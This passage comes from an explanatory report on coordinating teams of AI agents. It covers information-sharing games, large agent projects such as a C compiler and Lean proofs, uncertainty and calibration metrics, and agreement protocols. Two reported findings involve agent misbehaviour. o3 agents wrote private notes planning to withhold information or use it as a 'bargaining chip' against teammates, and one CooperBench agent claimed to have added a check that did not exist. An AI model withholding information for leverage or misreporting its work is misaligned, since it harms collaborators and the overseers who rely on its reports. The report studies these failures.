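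| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 completed only 17%, although it is more capable than o3-mini, which completed 50%. The paper's data don't show that this is typical, although its title suggests it is. The correlation between general ability and score was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight models.

When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks, and its main problem was sharing information. In 39% of the private notes that o3 agents wrote before acting, they planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. One agent called some information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had nothing to bargain for. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

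Withholding doesn't fully explain why o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17% when software made its requests for it, because o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the normal game. One possible explanation is that the software asked every holder of every missing piece and overwhelmed the agents with requests.

The explicit rules told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could. These rules doubled GPT-5-mini's score. The bonus paid the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece it shared, and almost tripled o3's score. Yadav and colleagues conclude that rules help models that struggle with the task, while bonuses help models that won't share. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this division well. It played almost perfectly when software did the sharing, but gained more from the rules than from the bonus. Telling agents to answer requests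 probably makes them more willing to share as well as better at the game.

Hiding the other agents' revenue, along with public notices and each agent's earlier private notes, raised GPT-5-mini's score by about half but lowered Sonnet 4's by 15%. Because the test hid all three at once, it is unclear which of them mattered.

All eight models are from 2025 or earlier, so a developer should test the current model before adding incentives. A rule to answer open requests before starting new work takes one line in the prompt and is worth including whatever the test shows.

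### Claiming work in large teams

Some much larger teams have succeeded at difficult work. The table compares three of them.

| | C compiler | Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | Navier–Stokes problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | 1,000 | about 10,000 in the successful group |
| Claiming work | lock files | a database, with a lead that assigned parts | not described |
| Sharing work | code repository and progress notes | code repository and database notes | messages within groups, and summaries passed between groups |
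| Checking work | tests and comparison with another compiler | a program that checks proofs | the same kind of program, after agents had found the proof |
| Structure from people | lock system, tests, some specialist roles | list of statements, one lead and 999 helpers | groups, starting problems and changes of direction |

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch in two weeks in early 2026, at a cost of just under $20,000. The agents had no orchestrator and did not message each other. To claim a task, an agent added a lock file, a text file named after the task, to a shared folder called `current_tasks`. Git, the software that managed the shared code, accepts changes only from an agent whose copy is up to date. If two agents claimed the same task, the slower one had to fetch the other's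 lock file before it could submit its own, and it then picked a different task. Agents deleted their lock files when they finished.

This rule adds very little overhead, but it only covers tasks, and two different tasks may involve the same file. Carlini reports frequent conflicts, which the agents usually resolved. The lock also fails if two agents give the same task different names, such as `fix_refund_amount` and `cents_bug`. Agents can also stop unexpectedly, as when one of Carlini's accidentally shut down the loop it was running in. An agent that crashes leaves its lock behind, so locks should expire.

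The agents made good progress while hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, because each could work on a different test. They got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel, which was a pass-or-fail task. Locks didn't help because there was only one task to claim, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in that selection, and further rounds could narrow down which files were involved. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files. Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to test pairs.

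Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ above 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how agents rewrote a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In Xena's post *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising the theorem by another route, calls the agents' proof complete.

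The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could use the graph to find unproved statements that were ready to work on, and each statement had its own file, so agents rarely got in each other's way. Dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days. 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report, adds that code from the failed attempts made up about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate.

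In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). A database can check that a task is free and assign it in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both get it, even if they ask at the same time. One agent led and had to divide the work among the other 999. The team took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

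This run was easier than the first because people had already done much of the work of dividing the problem. The team began with statements of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, along with 47 smaller results from the September proof. The agents still had to break the milestones into smaller parts and organise a team of 1,000, with no instructions beyond the roles of lead and helper.

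### How much structure agents make themselves

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The search took about 88 hours. Agents could communicate within their own group, and on this problem they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Most of the text was probably individual work, since there were roughly 48,000 tokens per message.

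People did much of the coordination between groups. They gave groups different versions of the problem and encouraged varied approaches. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help. OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents within a group divided their work, so we can't tell from its account whether 10,000 agents can organise themselves.

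Agents create structure on their own, but it may not be useful. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol that had three hours in Minecraft to "build a thriving civilization". An agent called Ada became the leader because its name came first in the directory. The agents kept a shared ration ledger, wrote rules, issued permits and sent about 5,900 messages. Despite this organization, they cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds and spent the run in crowded shelters, rationing food because they didn't have enough.

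A leader's value probably depends on the kind of decisions a task requires. In the token-budget scenarios, ranking the jobs solved most of the problem. When Anthropic made one agent the chief executive in its game-building experiment, the games were as bad as before, presumably because building a game takes many small agreements about how the parts fit together. Anthropic observes that agents cooperate well when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble working as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

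Smaller teams also have trouble keeping to a plan. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents with different roles in an online role-playing game, on tasks lasting more than 50 rounds. The best of four fairly small models completed 52% of the tasks. Agents confused their roles and failed to maintain shared plans between rounds.

### What machine-checkable results contributed

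In a Lean project, an agent that wants to use another agent's result needs only the exact statement and confirmation that Lean accepts the proof. It doesn't have to trust the other agent or read its reasoning. The refund function's description was much less exact, because "call it with the order total" left out the unit. Checks like Lean's catch mistakes and reduce how much agents have to tell each other. An agent also can't pass off a missing proof as finished, the way one *CooperBench* agent claimed to have added a promised check that didn't exist.

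Failed attempts also do less harm when a team can check results easily and reliably. If 999 agents fail to prove a statement and one succeeds, the team can keep the proof that works. With the group orders, by contrast, one agent acting too early could spoil the result for everyone.

Lean was available from the start of the first Fermat project, but the early attempts still failed. Lean's checking was enough once the agents had a shared record of what was proved and what was ready to work on. The compiler agents also had good tests, but 16 of them got stuck on one bug until Carlini changed the test to divide the work. A check seems to help a large team most when it applies to small parts that different agents can claim.

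After agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. This established that the result was correct, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that Lean guided the search.

A check also has to test the right thing. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement as written, but that statement could differ from the intended theorem. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic therefore used a separate program to compare the final statement with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean's standard mathematical library.

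These successes are a biased sample of large teams. Companies publish the runs that work, and OpenAI had started agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems before concentrating on the most promising one. All three projects also had a single goal, whereas the agents in *Worse Together* served users who wanted different things. Those agents could not have used a test to decide which user's job to drop until someone stated the priorities.

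Tests for software are also less complete than Lean's check of a proof. The C compiler passes 99% of most test suites and can build Linux, and the compiler expert Chris Lattner, quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, calls it "a competent textbook implementation". But it fails on some projects, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations off. Near the end of the project, Carlini tried to fix several of the compiler's faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

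## Obtaining an agent's uncertainty

The sample handoff message included a probability of 0.97 that passing the value 4000 refunds exactly 40 dollars. Developers can get such a number from a language model in several ways, each with its own typical error. Before choosing one, they need to decide what the number refers to.

### Three kinds of doubt

Suppose the orders agent reports that it is 70% sure a refund is right. It may be unsure of a fact, such as whether the refund function takes cents or dollars. It may be unsure what the task means, such as whether "refund the order" includes the delivery charge. Or the payment service may have timed out, so the agent doesn't know whether its last step worked.

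Reading the function's code would show which unit it takes, but no file shows whether the user wants the delivery charge refunded. The user can answer that question but probably doesn't know the unit. After a timeout, the agent should look up the payment's status, because retrying could refund the customer twice. A confidence of 70%, reported alone, could come from any of these situations, so a partner that receives it doesn't know what to do.

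*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 papers and reports new experiments. It makes similar distinctions and adds two categories, uncertainty that accumulates from earlier steps and uncertainty that an agent inherits from other agents. The categories overlap, since an agent can often reduce the noise in a search result by searching again.

An agent can underestimate the probability of one event while overestimating that of another. Late in long household tasks, one of Lin and colleagues' agents got individual steps right 31 percentage points more often than it predicted but overestimated its chance of completing the task by 42 points. This is another reason to state each probability for one specific event, as in the sample handoff message.

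### Scoring a set of probabilities

Two common scores compare stated probabilities with results. Let $p_i$ be the probability an agent gave to answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the average squared error:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar stated probabilities. For each group $b$, it takes the difference between the average stated probability $\bar{p}_b$ and the share of right answers $\bar{y}_b$, and weights it by the group's size $n_b$:

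$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert.$$

Suppose the payments agent has made ten claims about the code, and a developer has checked them all.

| Stated probability | Claims | Right | Squared errors, added up | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.68 | 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.02 |
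| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 |
| All | 10 | 7 | 2.11, so Brier = 0.211 | ECE = 0.11 |

Lower is better for both scores. An agent that gave every claim 70% would have done slightly better on the Brier score, at 0.21, and would have had a perfect ECE of 0. But its numbers would not have helped anyone decide which claims to check. A ranking score called AUROC measures this difference as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The payments agent scores 0.64 and the constant 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

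ECE also depends on how the claims are grouped. If all ten form one group, the average stated probability is 69% and the share of right answers is 70%. ECE falls to 0.01 because the agent's overconfidence at 0.9 and underconfidence at 0.3 cancel out. With only ten answers, even a perfectly calibrated agent stating these same probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.19 on average, so the 0.11 in the table is not evidence that the agent is miscalibrated.

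### Four ways to get a number

| Method | Procedure | Extra cost | Access needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote | Almost none | Token probabilities | Low scores for long answers |
| Verbalized probability | Ask the model to write a number | A few tokens | Text only | Numbers that are too high |
| Repeated sampling | Run the model several times and count its answers | One full run per sample | Text only | No warning when every run makes the same mistake |
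| Semantic entropy | Group the sampled answers by meaning and measure the spread | The samples plus comparisons between them | Text, plus a model that compares meanings | Wrong grouping of long answers |

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which researchers usually express as a logarithm. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a study of uncertainty in teams of agents, shows that wording the same answer at greater length can lower this number. One agent answered a biology question correctly in a few lines, with a log-probability of −13. After reading its peers' answers, it gave the same answer in a longer form, and the log-probability fell to −41.

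Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, but in Li and colleagues' tests it made the score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A better-targeted method shows the model its own answer and measures the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Lin and colleagues report early evidence that large models can judge their own claims this way, although training on human feedback can distort their confidence. Many providers of closed models don't reveal token probabilities, so neither method can be used with their models.

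Verbalized probabilities work with any model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort and about 0.12 at standard and high effort.

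Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. This baseline is harder to beat than it looks, because a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would score 0.24. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 is a clear failure, since stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Models can misjudge their chances of success by far more on much harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13 because others had already solved them, the model had solved them while making the list, or their wording was faulty. The model then solved 9 of the remaining 87.

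| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's estimates were poorly calibrated (Brier score 0.351, ECE 0.513), but they ranked problems well enough (AUROC 0.714) to be useful for choosing which one to try next. The model picked problems because its estimates for them were high, which favours problems it had overestimated. The calibration error might be smaller on problems that someone else chose.

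GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, was almost perfectly calibrated on average on easy material. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models in *ConfidenceBench*, stated 97.8% but was right 84.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 83% when it had to find answers in financial documents, even with only the relevant files and a lenient grader. Sánchez describes the models as equally confident on this task whether they were right or wrong.

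*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports progress in a narrower use, judging whether a text is faithful to its source. In GPT, Claude and Gemini models released after 2025, stated confidence matched accuracy more closely than in earlier generations. But the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that a calibration result for one task doesn't transfer to another, even for the same model.

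### Sampling and grouping by meaning

With repeated sampling, the developer runs the model several times on the same input. If 7 of 10 runs answer "cents", the sampled probability of "cents" is 70%. With only ten runs, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89%. Even ten samples at each of 20 steps require 200 model calls.

Sampling detects uncertainty only when it makes the answers vary. If a code comment wrongly gives the unit as dollars, all ten runs may repeat the error, giving the wrong unit a sampled probability of 100%. Some steps also can't be repeated safely. For example, a developer can't issue ten refunds to see how many succeed.

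Counting is harder when answers come as sentences. "It takes cents", "The unit is cents" and "Pass 4000 for 40 dollars" are three strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, handles this by having a second model compare the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If group $k$ contains a share $q_k$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

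$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same and grows as they spread over more meanings. Ten differently worded answers have an entropy of 2.30 if each counts as its own group. If seven mean cents and three mean dollars, grouping them by meaning gives an entropy of 0.61. The second model has to check all 45 pairs of answers in both directions.

Semantic entropy suits short factual answers better than agents' work. On long answers from debating teams, Li and colleagues found that it had an average AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50 with three models, no better than chance. Two long explanations can reach the same conclusion without each implying everything in the other. Comparing only the final answers raised the AUROC to between 0.54 and 0.56. Actions are harder still, as Lin and colleagues point out, because two different database queries can return the same result,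 and the same call can have different effects if something has changed between calls.

### What "probably" conveys

In free conversation, agents often express doubt in words. A developer can test whether a hedge matches how much the model's answers vary by asking the same question several times. If an agent writes "the function probably takes dollars" and 8 of 10 new runs also answer dollars, the hedge is reasonable. If only 5 do, "probably" is too strong, and stating the answer without a hedge would be worse.

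In 2024, Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva found that the models they tested usually answered decisively even when their repeated answers disagreed. When asked to hedge, the models did so in ways that poorly matched this disagreement. Lin and colleagues also cite evidence that models hedge less than people do. These findings mostly concern older models, so a developer should repeat the test on the current model.

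The receiving agent can also misread the sender's confidence. In 2024, Catarina Belém and colleagues asked ten models to turn phrases such as "probably" and "highly unlikely" into numbers that expressed the speaker's confidence. Seven interpreted the phrases much as people do. But the models' numbers also depended on whether the statement was true, so the models mixed the speaker's doubt with their own knowledge. An orders agent that expects payment functions to take cents might therefore read "probably dollars" as weaker than its partner meant. Sending a number avoids this problem, though the number may still be wrong.

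### Correcting the numbers with past answers

If a developer knows that an agent's 90% claims come true 80% of the time, a script can replace 90% with 80% before sending the message. Isotonic regression is a common way to fit such a correction. It finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases as the stated probability increases. For the ten claims above, it would change 0.3 to 0.5, 0.6 to 0.67 and 0.9 to 0.8, but these corrections are based on two, three and five claims respectively, which is too few for them to be usable.

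Lin and colleagues fitted this kind of correction to an agent that answered 300 questions by searching for documents. The correction reduced the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028. When fitted on only 25 labelled runs, it improved on the raw numbers in about three quarters of the random splits of the data. With 200 runs, it almost always did.

A correction can't make up for missing information, because it either keeps the order of a model's answers or makes their numbers equal. If a model gives its wrong answers higher numbers than its right ones, a correction won't reverse that. On household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so a failing run usually got a higher forecast than a successful one. The correction changed practically every forecast to about 11%, which made the calibration error almost zero but also made the forecasts useless for telling runs apart.

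A correction fitted on one task can make stated probabilities less accurate on another. A correction fitted to the five bands of conjectures would turn any stated probability above 90% into about 33%, but on the chart quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time when it stated 98%.

A correction fitted to one model can also fail on another. On the 300 search questions, Qwen2.5-32B underestimated its chances of success by 10 points in the early steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro overestimated them by 25. A correction fitted to Qwen's early steps would push Gemini's forecasts even higher. Correcting one agent's numbers also does not guarantee conversation calibration, which takes into account what the other agent has just sent.

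### How a chain hides an early error

Suppose a first agent finds an old manual and is 70% sure that the refund function takes dollars. It writes to a coding agent, "The function takes dollars." The coding agent writes the refund button on that basis and is 98% sure of its code. A testing agent compares the code with the message and reports 99%. If all three numbers are right, the button works with a probability of about

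$$0.70 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 \approx 0.68.$$

The testing agent's 99% is correct, but only as the probability that the code matches the message. The 70% was left out at the first handoff. To prevent this, each message has to pass on the assumptions it relies on and their probabilities.

The multiplication is valid here only because each later number assumes that the earlier steps were right. Multiplying the agents' overall success rates can give the wrong answer even if each agent is perfectly calibrated. Imagine two agents that rely on the same manual, which has a 50% chance of being up to date. Each is right half the time and says so. The product is 25%, but both are right 50% of the time, because they succeed and fail together. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, Lin and colleagues give

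$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

On household tasks, the product of the step success rates was 0.49 after 20 steps, which was too low, since 62% of runs were still free of mistakes at that point. Overconfidence makes the product too high. In chains of four exam-style questions, where the calibration error of each answer was 0.16 to 0.20, multiplying the stated probabilities gave an error of 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. A developer therefore can't know whether a product is too high or too low without checking it against finished runs.

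In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues had an agent state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. The agent had up to 6 steps for search questions and up to 50 for household tasks in a simulation called ALFWorld. The table shows how far the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Task | Runs that succeeded | Early steps | Late steps |
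|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | search | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | search | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | household | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | household | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four models became more overconfident as runs went on, though Gemini's late-run figure is based on only 13 forecasts. This is probably partly because successful runs finish early, so the runs still going tend to be in trouble. The agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. On the household tasks, a formula that used only the step number predicted success better than the agents did, with an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama. On the search questions, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did. A developer should therefore check whether an agent's forecasts predict success better than the step number does before relying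 on them.

In the household tasks, Qwen made its first mistake about a third of the way through a run on average, and Llama about a fifth. Both models were about 85% confident in their action at that step. In around 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but at most 10% of them succeeded, largely because undoing the damage had used up the available steps. These were single agents that could see their own history. An agent further down a chain sees only what its predecessor wrote, so it is presumably even less likely to notice a mistake.

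### Scoring the whole team's answer

*UMAS* responds to this problem by using every message in the conversation instead of only the final answer. It starts from the log-probability of each message. When an agent revises its answer after reading its peers, UMAS blends the old and new values:

$$c_{\text{blended}} = (1-w)\,c_{\text{old}} + w\,c_{\text{new}}.$$

The weight $w$ is larger when the peers were more confident than the agent had been. In the biology example, the agent's value fell from −13 to −41. One peer was about as confident as the agent and the other was much less confident, which gave a weight of 0.29 and a blended value of −21. The team's uncertainty is the negative of the average over all agents and rounds.

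Li and colleagues tested teams of three or four agents over three rounds on questions about general knowledge, medicine, mathematics and programming. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the final answer | 0.627 | 0.615 | 0.680 |
| Best of the methods that use only the final answer | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.689 |
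| Plain average over all messages | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.731 |
| UMAS | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.758 |

Most of the improvement comes from including the earlier messages. Using only the last round lowered UMAS's score, so a team that started out wrong seems to remain less reliable even after it has corrected itself. The method needs no extra model calls, whereas sampling each message five times would take 45 calls for three agents over three rounds.

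Text length explains part of UMAS's performance. Across the first two models, length alone had an AUROC of 0.663, higher than any method that used only the final answer. When Li and colleagues compared answers of similar length, UMAS fell from 0.745 to 0.693 but still led the best of those methods by 8 points.

They also ran whole teams five times and kept the answer with the lowest uncertainty. On algebra problems, this raised the accuracy of debating GPT-4o mini agents from 83.7% to 96.3%. Choosing with another uncertainty method reached 93.7%, so most of the gain came from having five runs to choose from.

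The blending rule gives a questionable result in one of the paper's examples. An agent first gave a wrong answer to a finance question, with a log-probability of −60. It then switched to the right answer in a long message with a log-probability of −183. Its peers had also written long messages, so UMAS treated the peers as unreliable and gave the new message a weight of only 0.11. The revised answer therefore received a value of −74, most of which came from the log-probability of the wrong answer.

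Lin and colleagues describe two other methods for scoring a whole run, though they did not include either in their experiments. SAUP gives more weight to steps that matter more in the current situation, and UProp samples alternative decisions to see where they diverge. SAUP needs labelled examples, so it takes more work to set up than UMAS. UProp needs repeated runs, so it takes more computation to use.

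UMAS needs token probabilities and produces an average log-probability, which a developer would have to convert to a percentage before sending it. It also assumes that the agents cooperate. If every agent in the refund team has read the same outdated comment and confidently writes "dollars", UMAS will report low uncertainty, even though the 40-dollar test would reveal the mistake.

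## Sending probabilities instead of decisions

An agent can tell its partner which option it would choose, or how likely it thinks each option is to be right. Sending the probabilities makes the message hardly any longer, but can provide evidence that the decision alone leaves out.

Suppose the refund button is safe to release unless both halves of the repository use an outdated library. Both are outdated in 20% of cases, and each of the other three combinations occurs in about 26.7%. If the payments agent finds that its half is up to date, a release is certain to be safe. If its half is outdated, a release is still safe with a probability of 0.267/0.467, or about 57%. It recommends a release either way, so the orders agent learns nothing from its decision. If the payments agent sent "100%" or "57%" instead, an orders agent whose own half is outdated would know whether to stop the release.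 Exchanging probabilities instead of only decisions raises the agents' accuracy in this example from 80% to 100%. The example is adapted from one by Shi and colleagues, who tested in October 2026 whether language models benefit from sending probabilities.

### What it takes to agree

The theory behind such exchanges began in 1976, when Robert Aumann proved that two agents cannot "agree to disagree" if they meet three conditions. They must have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for everything before they see any evidence. They must revise those probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for taking new evidence into account. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, which means that each agent knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The two estimates must then be equal, even if neither agent knows what evidence the other has.

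Two agents usually don't reach agreement by stating one probability each, because each changes its estimate when it hears the other's. They have to keep exchanging new estimates. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages are enough for honest agents to come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For them to differ by at most 10 percentage points in 90% of cases, that is roughly 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. This limit does not depend on how much each agent has read.

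Perfect Bayesian reasoning is much harder to achieve than a conversation of that length. Aaronson also designed a procedure for agents with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is a billion with the same tolerances.

Bayesian agents also respond to each other differently from how people do. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice hears this and answers 90%. Her figure already takes his into account, so she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, whereas few people would expect to be that persuasive.

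Language models meet these conditions only roughly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Atkinson, 2025) found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' theorem more closely, but it tested only models that had not yet been trained to be assistants. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) warns that agents exchanging numbers can give incompatible probabilities to a claim and its negation. For example, an agent might give 70% to "the function takes cents" and, when asked separately, 50% to "the function does not take cents".

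Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced Bayesian reasoning with a weaker requirement, conversation calibration. They had in mind a doctor and a medical model that discuss one patient after another, each with information the other lacks. Let $\hat{p}_k$ be the probabilities sent in round $k$ and $a^*$ the right answer. The conversation is calibrated if the first report is calibrated and every later one satisfies

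$$\Pr(a^* = a \mid \hat{p}_k, \hat{p}_{k-1}) = \hat{p}_k(a).$$

Claims made at 70% must come true 70% of the time, whatever number the other agent has just sent. An agent can be calibrated overall and still fail this test. Suppose the orders agent makes 200 claims at 70%, and 140 are right. The payments agent had just sent 90% before 100 of these claims, and 55 of those are right. It had just sent 30% before the other 100, and 85 of those are right. The orders agent moves its numbers too far toward its partner's. If the payments agent treats each 70% as accurate, it will trust the claims that follow a 90% too much and those that follow a 30% too little.

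The requirement looks only at the two latest reports, so a developer can check it with a manageable amount of data. It is also enough to guarantee agreement. Take a yes-or-no question whose answer $y$ is 1 or 0, and let $q$ be one agent's report and $p$ the other's reply. If the reply is calibrated given both numbers, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(q-p)^2].$$

The reply therefore lowers the average squared error by the average squared difference between the two reports. If the agents still differ by at least $\varepsilon$ on a share $\delta$ of the questions, the error falls by at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$ in that round. The error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such rounds. This limit matches Aaronson's, but the agents no longer need a common prior, or any prior.

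Collina and colleagues also proved a version for agents that send only decisions. These agents agree when each regards the other's choice as nearly as good as its own, which takes at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$ rounds, or 100 with the tolerances above. Agents may therefore agree on a decision sooner than on a probability. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one question Aaronson's result leaves open is when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

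### Agreeing without combining the evidence

The refund task shows how two agents can agree and still miss the answer. A stored total needs converting only if the two halves of the repository use different units. Suppose cents and dollars are equally likely in each half. The payments agent knows that its function takes cents but not which unit the totals are in, so it puts the chance that they need converting at 50%. The orders agent knows only that the totals are in dollars, so it also says 50%. They agree immediately, and both are calibrated, but if either had named its unit, the other would have known for certain that the totals need converting.

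*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with two random bits. The example has the same structure as the three-coin puzzle, where seeing two coins left the answer at 50%.

The result changes if one unit is more common. Suppose 70% of shops store totals in dollars, and both agents know this. A payments agent whose function takes cents will report a 70% chance that totals need converting, and one whose function takes dollars will report 30%. The orders agent can work out from that number which unit the function takes. In general, an agent can infer a fact from a reported probability only if the fact changes that probability.

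Agents can also agree on a confident probability that doesn't reflect their combined information. In an example from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), two agents see the same coin toss, and each also sees a private bit. They estimate the probability that their bits differ, which is 10% after heads and 90% after tails. After heads, both agents say 10% and neither has a reason to change its estimate, although comparing the two bits would settle the question.

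*Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition under which agreement does combine the evidence. The condition is that whenever the joint evidence allows a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one agent can improve on that guess, even if only slightly, using only its own evidence. The refund example with equally likely units violates this condition because each half of the evidence is useless without the other. The paper also proves that, whatever the prior, two Bayesian agents that agree are at least as accurate as the best linear formula using all their evidence. In a linear formula, each fact raises or lowers the prediction by a fixed amount, regardless of the other facts.

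Agents that exchange decisions can also be slow to agree. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that agents which keep sending their preferred action may need arbitrarily many bits, even in games where a short exchange would be enough. Agreement among language models can also be weak evidence that they are right, because communication can cause agents to make the same mistakes, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*.

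### A task in which decisions get stuck

Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which every probability passes on one new piece of evidence and decisions pass on only the first. It involves $K$ bits $b_1, \ldots, b_K$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Alice sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob the even-numbered ones. Let $S_j = b_1 b_2 \cdots b_j$ be the product of the first $j$ bits, which is $+1$ if an even number of them are negative and $-1$ otherwise. The probability that the right answer is "yes" is

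$$p^* = \frac{1}{2} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j S_j,$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ are positive, add up to less than one half and are known to both agents. Each product depends on the one before, much as a step in an argument depends on earlier steps.

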